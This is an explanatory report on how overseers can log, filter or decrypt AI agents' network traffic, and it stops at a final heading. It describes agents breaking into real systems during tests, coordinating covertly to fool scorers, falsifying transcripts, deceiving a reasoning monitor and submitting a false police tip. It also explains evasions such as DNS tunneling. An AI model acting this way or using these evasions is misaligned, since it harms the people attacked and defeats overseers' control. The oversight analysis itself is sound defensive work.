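# Whether overseers of AI agents should inspect encrypted traffic content

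## What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, running programs and opening network connections. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent has software that executes what the model proposes and feeds the result back for the next step. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company laptops, uses a working definition of an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its environment, such as a command shell or a browser. Coding agents were the first to become everyday tools. They read a developer's files, run the tests, install missing software and change the code with the developer's access rights.

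An agent's overseer is the laboratory, employer, platform operator or evaluator responsible for knowing and limiting what it does. Much of what the overseer would like to know crosses the network encrypted. The overseer can record only which servers the agent contacted, or can arrange to decrypt the traffic and read it. To choose sensibly, the overseer needs to know what encryption conceals.

Agents use HTTPS for nearly all their communication with the outside world. HTTPS is web traffic carried over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts a connection and lets a program check which server it has reached. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so every turn of the loop is an HTTPS request. Package registries, documentation sites and code-hosting services also use HTTPS, as do many of the external tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP),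 a common standard for connecting agents to tools. However, Canale and Soulis point out that an MCP server can run as a subprocess on the agent's own machine, and that an agent with a local model sends that model nothing over the external network. A program can also open a raw connection in another protocol, though an overseer can forbid this. For example, the agent sandbox that Docker's *Network policies* describes blocks all outbound connections except HTTP and HTTPS.

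### One connection in order

An agent might need a package from registry.npmjs.org, the main public registry for JavaScript code, while an observer sits between them on the network, for instance at the company's router.

Before connecting to a server, the agent's machine has to turn the server's name into a numerical address. It does this by querying the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Ordinary DNS queries are unencrypted, so the observer can read the name before the connection begins. But some programs encrypt their DNS queries, and a machine that looked up the name recently may still have the answer in memory and send no query.

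Next the machine opens a connection to that address, normally on port 443, the standard port for HTTPS. The observer sees only the address, the port and the time. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), which describes a system that vets a coding agent's actions before the operating system carries them out, notes that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker look alike at this point, since both are connections to some address on port 443. The address may not identify the service either, because content-delivery networks can serve unrelated customers' sites from the same address.

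The TLS handshake comes next. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* specifies the order of its messages. The agent's machine first sends a ClientHello message, which contains a random number, the encryption methods it supports and its half of a key exchange. The ClientHello normally also contains the Server Name Indication (SNI), a field that names the server the program is trying to reach. The server needs the name this early because it may host many sites, each with its own certificate, and must choose which certificate to present. The observer can read the name too. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes the SNI as perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 still leaves unencrypted, and defines a way to encrypt it.

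The server answers with a ServerHello and its own half of the key exchange. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys, but an eavesdropper who has copied both messages cannot. From here on, the two sides encrypt everything, including the rest of the handshake.

The key exchange sets up an encrypted connection, and the certificate check establishes who is at the other end. The server sends its certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to registry.npmjs.org, followed by a signature over the whole handshake that only the holder of the matching private key could produce. The agent's machine accepts the certificate if the chain of signatures leads back to a root certificate that the machine already trusts to sign other certificates. Without this check, someone in the middle could run one key exchange with the agent and another with the server, and read everything that passed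 between them. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes how inspection products get around the check by having their own root certificate installed on the machine. In TLS 1.3 the server encrypts its certificate, so a passive observer learns nothing from it, although earlier versions sent it unencrypted.

The agent sends its request only at this point. The request has a method (GET to fetch something, POST or PUT to send something), a path that identifies the package, headers that may include passwords or access keys, and often a body. The server replies with a status code, such as 200 for success, and a body. TLS encrypts all of this. The observer can still see roughly how many bytes moved in each direction and when. As Rescorla states, TLS does not hide the length of the data, though either side may pad its messages to obscure it. One connection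 can also carry many requests in succession, so the observer cannot reliably count them.

*Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, an undated practitioner's guide, describes what a packet capture revealed without decryption when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetched the page example.com. Claude Code ran with its own network interface because packet capture on Linux works by interface, and a shared one would have mixed in traffic from other programs on the machine. The server names in the capture showed eight connections to Anthropic's model service, three to an MCP server in the agent's configuration, one to example.com and one to a company that collects usage data. These names were enough to establish that the fetch went directly from the user's machine to the site, not through Anthropic.

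Even a carefully kept list of the destinations an agent contacts can omit the sites consulted in a web search. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *ANT*, a dataset of recorded agent traffic, that Claude Code delegates searches to the servers behind the model. Those servers consult the sites, so on the user's side the search is just more traffic to the model provider.

### What sizes and timing give away

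Packet sizes and timing reveal some information even when the content is encrypted. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) held the prompt fixed and found that 176 statistics derived from the direction, length and timing of encrypted packets were enough to identify reliably which of ten language models had produced the traffic.

Working out what an agent is doing is harder. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026), a classifier using only metadata identified which of nine kinds of task an agent was doing 66% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The same method was right 92% of the time on ordinary traffic between the components of large web services, so agent traffic does not seem to be unusually revealing.

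Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recorded 3,114 agent runs, some on harmless tasks and some on cyberattacks, and gave 13 existing traffic-analysis methods the sizes, directions and timing of the packets, with the addresses masked. The best method assigned 73% of the test runs to the right one of five scenarios. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so labeling every run harmless would also have scored 90%. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Attacks on websites were easier to detect because scanning and probing produce distinctive traffic. Four methods that caught nearly all of those attacks missed every case of malicious code generation and sandbox evasion, which produce traffic similar to that of ordinary programming.

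An overseer who could also see traffic destinations would probably get better results than these masked tests. It is less clear that destinations would help detect malicious code, since an agent writing malware and one writing a spreadsheet importer may both connect only to the same model provider.

### Three levels of inspection

Host-level inspection means recording connections, or deciding whether to allow them, by destination, time and volume. It needs no decryption because an observer at the router can read this information. Request-level inspection means reading the method, path and status of each web request, but not its body. Content-level inspection means reading full requests and responses, including their bodies. Request-level inspection reads less than content-level inspection, but it also needs access to decrypted traffic, because TLS encrypts the method, path and status as well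 as the body.

The word "host" can mean either the remote server or the machine on which a program runs. Docker's documentation uses both meanings on a single page. The filtering proxy runs "on your host", which is the user's computer, while the Host column in the log lists remote destinations. In "host-level inspection", the host is always the remote server. Reading content on the agent's own machine, before encryption or after decryption, is a different technique called endpoint reading.

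A host-level record can be very sparse. *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner, 2026) simulates a team of agents exploring a map and keeps only a grid of who messaged whom, with the number of delivered and failed messages in each cell. In the simplest arrangement, every agent reports to one coordinator, so a message between any two other agents would appear in a cell that should be empty. None of the four scenarios described includes a misbehaving agent, so the grid's value as an alarm has not been tested there. A real coding agent also has no fixed set of contacts unless the overseer imposes one, for example with an allowlist, which permits listed destinations and blocks all others.

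Request-level records are more detailed than host-level logs. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) told nine coding agents to get the documentation at a particular web address and logged what reached the server, which decrypts its own traffic. Five agents sent a single request. Antigravity and Cursor each sent a short probe and then the real request, Junie made three requests in sequence, and Cline made four, including a sweep for machine-readable descriptions of the service. A host-level log would show contact with one server in all nine cases.

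### A sample session

Suppose a coding agent at a small company is writing a program to import payment records. It installs a package, reads a page of documentation, calls its model provider throughout, and finally uploads a file to GitHub. The table shows what each level of inspection would record. Its package, page and repository names and all its figures are invented.

| What the agent does | Host-level log | Request-level log adds | Content-level log adds |
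|---|---|---|---|
| Installs a package | 10:02:11, registry.npmjs.org:443, 3 KB out, 410 KB in | GET /table-reader → 200; GET /table-reader/-/table-reader-2.1.0.tgz → 200 | The package's description and the full archive, including a script that runs on installation |
| Reads documentation | 10:03:40, docs.ledger.example:443, 1 KB out, 62 KB in | GET /api/authentication → 200 | The full text of the page |
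| Calls its model provider | 10:01:58 to 10:06:30, api.anthropic.com:443, 640 KB out, 48 KB in | POST /v1/messages → 200, nine times | The developer's instructions, source code, the documentation page again, the model's replies and tool calls, and the company's API key |
| Uploads a file | 10:06:12, api.github.com:443, 19 KB out, 4 KB in | PUT /repos/acme-data/importer/contents/config/settings.yml → 201 | The file in encoded form; once decoded, it has a database password on line 14 |

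The levels differ most for the upload. The host-level entry shows that 19 KB went to GitHub, and it would look the same if the agent had sent the file to a stranger's account. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain like github.com gives an agent access to anything on it, including content from other users, and that an agent could leak data that way. The path in the request-level entry shows whose repository received the file and includes a file name that might make a careful reader suspicious, but the password appears only at the content level.

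The request-level log of calls to the model provider is almost useless, because its nine identical lines show only that the agent called the model nine times. An overseer can learn a lot from the path when a service puts the important details there, as the package registry does, but very little when the service puts them in the body. MCP traffic usually puts them in the body, since a tool's arguments travel inside the message. An overseer who decrypts traffic but keeps only the paths will therefore still miss much of what an agent asks its tools to do.

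The documentation page poses a different risk, which comes from the response. Someone could plant text in the page to make the agent follow their instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The host-level and request-level entries would be the same as for a clean page. The planted text would appear in the response body, and again in the next call to the model provider, where the agent passes along what it has read.

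The content-level column is also the one that an attacker or a curious colleague would most like to read, because it puts the company's source code, API key and database password in one place. For another task, it might include somebody's medical correspondence. To fill in that column from the network, the overseer has to put a proxy where the agent expects the real server and make the agent trust it. How much of the request-level and content-level columns does an overseer need, and how much would getting them weaken the security of the connection and the privacy of the people whose data passes through it?

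## What an overseer needs to know about an agent's connections

How much an overseer needs to read depends on what they want to find out. The table lists seven questions an overseer might ask about an agent's connections, with the least visibility usually needed to answer each one and a case where that visibility is not enough.

| Question | Least visibility that usually answers it | When it is not enough |
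|---|---|---|
| Did the agent reach the internet at all? | Host-level: any connection to an outside address | The task requires internet access |
| Which hosts did it contact? | Host-level, with server names | Another machine makes the final connection |
| How much data left? | Host-level: bytes sent | The secret is only a few bytes long |
| Under whose account did it act? | Content-level: the key or cookie in the headers | Nobody knows whose key it is |
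| Was the action permitted at that host? | Request-level if the method and path describe the action, otherwise content-level | No rule covers the action |
| What did the agent disclose? | Content-level: outgoing bodies | The agent encrypted the data before sending it |
| What instructions came back? | Content-level: incoming bodies | The planted text looks like ordinary text |

An overseer can most easily find out whether the agent reached the internet at all. If a test is supposed to run in isolation, the agent should make no connections to outside addresses, so a single one in the log is enough to raise an alarm. The overseer doesn't need the server's name, let alone the content. But the log has to be recorded at a point that all of the agent's traffic must cross, or it will miss connections made by another route.

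To know which hosts an agent contacted, the overseer needs their names as well as their addresses, and DNS queries and the SNI usually supply the names. These identify only the server the agent connects to directly. When the agent works through a remote machine, as in Claude Code's web searches, the log doesn't show which hosts that machine contacted.

Byte counts show how much data an agent sent. If an agent that should be editing a few files sends out 4 GB, the overseer should investigate, whatever the data was. Small leaks are harder to spot this way. In the sample session, the upload that contained the password was far smaller than the routine traffic to the model provider. Even then, the count puts an upper limit on how much could have leaked. A 19 KB upload, for example, can't hold a large customer database.

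Web services mostly identify callers by a key, token or cookie in the request headers. Request-level inspection leaves out the headers, so an overseer needs content-level access to find out which account the agent used, although it could keep only a fingerprint of the key. The path doesn't identify the account, because a request made with a developer's personal key would show the same path as one made with a shared company key. An overseer can often avoid decrypting traffic by giving the agent a single account and reading the service's activity log. This stops working if the agent finds someone else's credentials or registers its own account, and agents did both in 2026.

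To decide whether an action was permitted, an overseer needs a description of the action and a rule to compare it with. If nobody has written a rule, even reading all the traffic won't settle the question. Reading a public GitHub repository and uploading a file to it involve the same host, but the HTTP method and path usually distinguish them. The method is an imperfect guide, because many sites use POST for harmless searches and a badly designed site may accept changes through GET. For an MCP tool call, the overseer needs the request body.

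The bodies of outgoing requests contain what the agent disclosed, and the bodies of incoming responses contain any instructions it received. There is no good substitute for reading them. A host's reputation is little guide to the text on it when strangers can post there, as they can on many of the sites most useful to a coding agent.

The table covers what the overseer must see, and a network proxy is only one place to see it. An agent's transcript, which is the agent software's record of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results, often contains the same requests and responses in readable form. Several incidents in 2026 show how much each kind of record would have helped. None of the organizations involved published a full destination log, so the claims below about such logs are inferred from the events they described.

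### Test runs that were supposed to be offline

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) provides the clearest case for host-level logs. Anthropic had been giving its Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the test environments did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied them. After reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations.

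In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude then used that company's credentials. In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded the target was real.

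A destination log would probably have exposed all of these runs, since no outside connections were expected. Anthropic says that reviewing network logs more thoroughly and checking all routes to the internet beforehand could have helped. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alarm on the first outside connection might well have left time to intervene.

The fact that the agent had connected at all would have been more useful than the host names in the log. Someone skimming for unfamiliar hosts could easily have passed over the real company, because its domain matched the name in the exercise. Programming agents ordinarily connect to PyPI, but it takes uploads at a different host name from the one that serves its pages, so a careful reader might have noticed that the agent was publishing something. The scan of 9,000 targets would have been easy to notice.

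Only the traffic's content would have shown that the package was malicious, or which credentials and records Claude took. Anthropic already had much of this content in the transcripts, but although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, nobody noticed until Anthropic went looking on July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed its own breach. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either.

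In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic reported that its first review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Only about one in 23,500 of the runs first reviewed was harmful. Because harmful runs were so rare, a log showing which runs made any outside connection would have been a useful first filter, and simpler than looking for signs of internet access in the agents' own records.

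Content also turned out to be a poor guide to why the models acted as they did. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly said so. In September Anthropic withdrew that claim as too strong. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A rule that raises an alarm at any outside address can't be talked out of it in this way. (New monitors that block actions as they happen did catch these behaviors reliably.)

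Mythos 5 briefly recognized that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then decided it was in a simulation. It did so partly because it didn't recognize the genuine certificate authorities, the organizations whose root certificates vouch for websites. An intercepting proxy would have presented certificates from a private authority, giving the model a better reason for the same mistake. Nobody seems to have tested whether interception makes agents more likely to treat real systems as simulated, but an overseer running security tests should consider the possibility.

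A simple alarm on outside connections is no use when the agent is supposed to be online. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for similar exercises, which was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The other 34 runs could also have included outside connections, so an overseer would have needed at least a list of in-scope hosts to tell the runs apart, and probably a record of what the agent did at hosts it had good reason to visit.

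### Two message boards

OpenAI's agents used improvised message boards in two incidents, one on a public wiki and one inside OpenAI's infrastructure. A destination log would have been much more useful in the wiki incident than in the internal one.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. They posted under 3,700 names they had given themselves, shared test answers and discussed how to get past their restrictions. The agents were doing timed web-retrieval tasks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) explains that OpenAI meant them to read the internet but not write to it. OpenAI acknowledged the incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges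 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

Any single visit to DSEWiki would have looked normal in a destination log, since fetching web pages was the agents' job, but the total number of visits probably would not have. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. An overseer who counted visits per host across all agents would have had good reason to ask why so many were going to one abandoned wiki. The destination log wouldn't have shown that the agents were writing, which they weren't supposed to do. A request-level log very likely would have, because wikis normally receive edits as POST requests.

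The messages were on a public website, so the overseer could have found the board from the host-level log and read it in a browser, without decrypting any traffic. A human moderator had noticed the messages by June 2, two weeks before the busiest period, and started cleaning up.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the other board, which involved roughly 1,200 agents. Two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal package repository, a server from which they were supposed to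 download software. Much of the discussion was about how to fool the test's automated scorer. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that both OpenAI and the researchers who studied the wiki treat the incidents as unrelated. The incidents are easy to confuse because they happened within weeks of each other and both involved OpenAI agents leaving each other notes.

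For the internal board, a destination log would have shown agents connecting to their package repository, as they were supposed to. An alarm on outside connections would not have gone off, because the traffic never had to leave OpenAI's systems. An unusual number of requests might have revealed the board, but software downloads are irregular and often large. To see that the agents were talking to each other, an overseer would have had to read the requests or look at what was stored in the repository. OpenAI ran the repository, so it could in principle have checked the stored contents without intercepting any traffic.

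The attack on Hugging Face would have been easier to detect, because agents in a sealed test have no reason to contact it and a boundary log that listed it would have been alarming. But if the agents worked through machines that OpenAI didn't control, OpenAI's log would have listed those machines instead. An agent that trains AI models also contacts Hugging Face routinely, so in its log the name alone wouldn't distinguish a download from a break-in.

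### The false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behavior found in the company's models. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its page-fetching tool. Some cases involved the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

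On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a Philadelphia police tip form. The model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's report, notes that the page contained no description.

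In a destination log, the police website would have been one of many random sites. An allowlist or list of expected hosts could not have flagged it, because the test was designed to visit unexpected hosts. The tip was also too short to stand out by size. A request-level log would probably have shown a POST to a page on a police website, and a simple rule that had a human review every POST to a government site could have caught it that night without storing the message. To establish that the tip was false, the reviewer would have needed to read both the claim the model sent and the page it received, which gave no basis for the claim.

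It is less clear whether the model broke a rule. Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but they didn't forbid submitting forms in general. An automated check of the agent's actions against those instructions might have let the tip through even with access to the full text, unless the check counted a false witness statement as destructive. A human reviewer seems less likely to have let it through.

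Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police hadn't noticed it either, because the notification had gone to spam, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The department called the delay unacceptable, and Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Decrypting the network traffic would have given Anthropic only a second copy of evidence that was already in its logs but that nobody had read.

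The same is true of the offline tests, where the transcripts had been available for months. These incidents are therefore good evidence for reviewing records promptly but weak evidence for intercepting traffic. However, they come from laboratories that run their own agents and keep detailed transcripts. An employer whose staff use another company's agent may have no such record, and interception could then supply the missing content.

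### Mistakes, planted instructions and hostile code

An agent can do harm because it makes a mistake, because someone has misled it, or because it or code it runs is working against the overseer. The overseer needs different records in each case.

An honest agent that makes mistakes, as in the case of the false police tip, uses the connections the overseer set up, and its transcript accurately records its actions. The overseer can answer nearly all the questions in the table from a host-level log and the transcript, and can use request-level rules to pick out the actions worth reading about. The offline tests partly fit this description too. Anthropic found that Claude's explanations for its actions were unreliable but that it never tried to conceal evidence, so an overseer can trust the record of what such an agent did without trusting its explanations.

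Prompt injection makes incoming content much more important to inspect. The agent's transcript may still be accurate, but by the time anyone reads it, the agent may have carried out the attacker's instructions. To prevent that, something has to examine the incoming text before the agent acts on it. A host-level log can help the overseer notice or block a connection to an unfamiliar server, but it doesn't help if the agent sends data to an attacker's account on a service it normally uses.

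None of the incidents above began with an outsider planting text, but agents did redirect one another through the internal message board. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed work on, and Wijk and colleagues traced assignments from it to 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. This wasn't an ordinary injection attack, because the senders were fellow agents and the recipients were mostly willing. Still, it shows that text from a trusted internal server can redirect many agents, and a destination log would not have included that text.

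Hostile code is the hardest case for content inspection. A malicious program can ignore the overseer's proxy settings, reject the overseer's root certificate, or encrypt data before sending it. If the network forces all traffic through the proxy, the first two methods make the connection fail, but the third gets data through in a form the overseer can't read. The host-level log still shows that data went somewhere. For instance, when the security company's scanner ran the package that Mythos 5 had published, the hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up. The company's destination log would presumably have contained an unfamiliar host, whether or not anyone could read what was sent.

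An agent acting against its overseer may also tamper with its transcript. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. The falsifications were all small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. Still, some agents can alter their transcripts, which is a risk for an overseer who relies only on them.

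The overseer therefore needs at least one record that the agent cannot write to, such as a log kept on separate network equipment. The log is more useful when compared with the transcript. If it shows a connection at 3:14 and the transcript has no tool call to explain it, then either the agent's software does something the overseer didn't know about or someone has changed the transcript. This comparison requires only times, destinations and volumes. It would miss an agent that hides messages in connections it is expected to make, as the agents on the internal board did. To catch those messages, the overseer has to read the content, either on the network or at the server that receives it.

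## Controlling and recording destinations without decrypting

An overseer can control where an agent connects, and keep a record that the agent can't edit, while the agent's traffic stays encrypted. The usual method is to block all outgoing connections except those through a proxy, which checks the name of each destination against an allowlist and logs its decision. Because the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, the agent's software still checks the real server's certificate, and nobody new sees the data.

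### How the proxy decides

When an agent behind such a proxy needs a package from registry.npmjs.org, its software sends the proxy the request "CONNECT registry.npmjs.org:443" instead of connecting to the registry directly. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up the registry's address, connects to it and copies bytes in both directions. The TLS handshake takes place inside this tunnel, between the agent's machine and the registry, so the proxy can't read what follows. If the name isn't on the list, the proxy refuses the request and never contacts the server.

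Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway* documents a small proxy of this kind for coding agents. Its default list covers general services such as GitHub, Google's APIs and PyPI. An entry matches one exact name or, if it starts with a dot, every name with that ending. The list applies to everything that uses the gateway, so a project that needs more destinations runs a second gateway on another port instead of widening the list for everyone. The documentation describes the control as "host-level, not payload-level". The gateway can't distinguish between paths on the same server, so an overseer who wants to filter by path or content needs a heavier tool.

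A proxy controls only the traffic that reaches it. Most programs get its address from a setting such as HTTPS_PROXY, and a program that doesn't use the setting will try to connect directly. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes how a developer ran coding agents in a virtual machine on a Mac and installed Squid, a widely used open-source proxy, on the Mac itself. Gradle, a build tool, needed its own proxy settings. To block direct connections, the developer added firewall rules to the virtual machine that dropped all outgoing traffic except connections to the proxy, DNS queries and traffic to local containers. The developer tested the rules by trying to reach the internet with the proxy settings turned off.

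Keeping the rules in force took more work than writing them. They disappeared when the virtual machine restarted, and they had to load after the container software, which adds its own rules. If they failed to load, the agents would have unrestricted internet access, possibly without anyone noticing, so the developer added a flashing warning to the command prompt. Cutting off the network on failure would have been safer, but the developer tried this and got locked out, because the virtual machine was controlled over that network. An overseer running many agents would do better to put the block in equipment that blocks all traffic when it fails.

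The INNOQ allowlist has 12 entries and rarely needs changing. It can be that short because the agents fetch packages and call model providers but don't search the web. The developer does research in a separate browser chatbot that has little access to private data. A research agent that has to read whatever pages it finds would need a much longer allowlist, or would have to run without one.

Microsoft offers a similar control for agents that run on its Foundry platform. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that needs one finance service and one vendor service. The policy allows those two and denies everything else. In Audit mode the overseer observes the agent's calls, and in Enforced mode the platform blocks any that the policy denies. Imam recommends using exact names rather than broad wildcards, and testing one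 call that should succeed and one that should fail. The platform's own connections remain open even when the policy denies everything else. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft doesn't intend it for production use.

Audit mode is a good way to find out which destinations a task needs, but it doesn't show whether they are suitable. If the agent visits an unsuitable site during the audit and someone copies the whole log into the allowlist, the policy will permit that site from then on.

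Larger organizations often run agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. Its standard network rules identify outside servers by address. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) points out that this doesn't work well for services whose addresses change. Rules need to use domain names instead, which Microsoft's and Google's managed versions of Kubernetes support. Amazon's built-in network policy doesn't, so its customers have to add other software or force traffic through a proxy. Google's version, however, handles at most 50 addresses per name, and Microsoft warns of possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one pod, the basic unit in which Kubernetes runs programs.

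The log should record refused connections as well as permitted ones. Podala Narasimha regards a sudden rise in refused tool calls as a strong sign that a prompt injection is under way, and a rise in refused connections deserves the same attention. An agent that tries to reach a server it has never needed may have misread its task or be following someone else's instructions, and the overseer can start investigating without knowing which.

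### Why enforcement must be outside the agent

Putting the allowlist in the agent's own web-fetching tool would be simpler, but as Imam notes, a rule inside one tool applies only to calls that go through that tool. An agent with a command shell can write a script that connects directly, and any package it installs can also connect directly. If the agent can edit the file that contains the allowlist, it can add entries.

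In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source assistants: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They ran each in a virtual machine that they reset before every test, and used a monitor in the operating system to see what the assistant actually did. In one attack, someone who could send the assistant messages tried to make it fetch an arbitrary web address. The attack worked at least once in three tries on every assistant except NemoClaw.

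NemoClaw is unmodified OpenClaw inside a container with a separate gateway that filters its connections, which makes comparing the two especially useful. The same agent failed the test without the outside filter and passed with it. IronClaw had an allowlist for tools that ran in its own sandbox, but the fetch still got through. This is one attack on four products in their recommended configurations, so it doesn't establish how well outside filters work in general, but it fits the reasoning.

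Pirch and colleagues also tampered with the log files of three of the four assistants, including NemoClaw, which is another reason to keep the log on a separate machine. The INNOQ firewall rules are inside the virtual machine, but only its administrator account can change them, and the agents don't have that account. This is weaker than keeping the rules on a separate machine, since an agent that gained administrator rights could remove them. Some systems enforce their rules in the operating system's kernel, which can hold a connection until a checker approves it.

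After its models attacked real systems during tests that should have been offline, Anthropic adopted an allowlist with a single destination. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes it the default for cybersecurity evaluations to run the agent in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's own API, the service through which software calls the model. The API keys stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic follows this rule and has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the same. It has also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

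Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on the test environment being configured correctly. Evaluators should now verify the configuration before every evaluation and have the model try to break out under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The second sandbox matters because outside enforcement fails if the agent can get through the barrier between it and the enforcer, and OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

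### Name lookups can carry data

An agent can use DNS lookups to send information out without connecting to the recipient, so a log of connections alone won't show the transfer. This technique is called DNS tunneling. Suppose the agent has stolen the password "bluebird7" and looks up the name bluebird7.attacker.example. The company's DNS server doesn't know the address, so it asks the server responsible for attacker.example. The attacker runs that server and can read the password in the query. The reply can carry instructions back. A name has room for only about 250 characters, so a large file would take many lookups, but a password or access key fits in one.

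The INNOQ firewall lets DNS queries through to any server, a gap the developer plans to close. A comment in the configuration suggests allowing queries only to particular DNS servers. That would make the queries easier to log, but it wouldn't stop tunneling, because an ordinary DNS server forwards queries it can't answer to a server that can. Podala Narasimha's sample policy has the same weakness because it sends the agent's lookups to the cluster's own DNS server but lets the agent look up any name.

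Lookups therefore need an allowlist too. The overseer can run a DNS server that answers queries for permitted names and refuses the rest without forwarding them. A simpler option is a CONNECT proxy, which looks up the destination itself, so the agent's machine may not need outside DNS and the overseer can block it. Encrypted DNS services also need to be blocked, and a default refusal does this as long as nobody puts one on the allowlist. Agents may notice a gap like this, since they discussed ways around their restrictions in the wiki incident that OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026.

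### One permitted host, many accounts

Even a perfectly enforced allowlist controls only which server the agent reaches. Many servers hold accounts for millions of unrelated people, and a connection to the company's account looks the same as a connection to an attacker's.

In a second attack, Pirch and colleagues tried to make each of the four assistants send messages to people it had no permission to contact. All four did, including NemoClaw, whose filter had blocked the arbitrary web fetch. The assistants needed access to the messaging service because their users talked to them through it. A network filter can identify the service but not the recipient. The researchers suggest adding a filter inside the application to restrict which accounts the agent may contact.

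Cloud storage and code-hosting sites raise the same problem, as the GitHub upload in the sample session showed. The size of an upload sometimes helps identify an improper one, but a proper upload can easily be larger.

Anthropic's one-entry rule doesn't fully avoid the problem either, because the remaining connection leads to a service with many customers. Podala Narasimha lists the model provider as a route for data that the overseer can't close, since the agent has to send it whatever the model needs to read. If planted text gave the agent an attacker's API key, the agent might also be able to send files to the attacker's account at the same provider. If the proper key stays outside the sandbox, a component there has to add it to each request, and that component can prevent this attack by replacing any key the agent supplies.

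Overseers can reduce the problem without decrypting anything if they have some control over the destination. An agent that needs packages can use an internal copy of the registry that accepts downloads but not uploads. Blocking uploads matters because agents can use a repository to exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did with an internal one. Cloud customers can sometimes give the agent a private connection to a service, or use the provider's own controls. Podala Narasimha cites Google's VPC Service Controls, which limit where data can flow even when the caller has valid credentials. These measures don't help with a public website where anyone can open an account.

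### Shared addresses and hidden names

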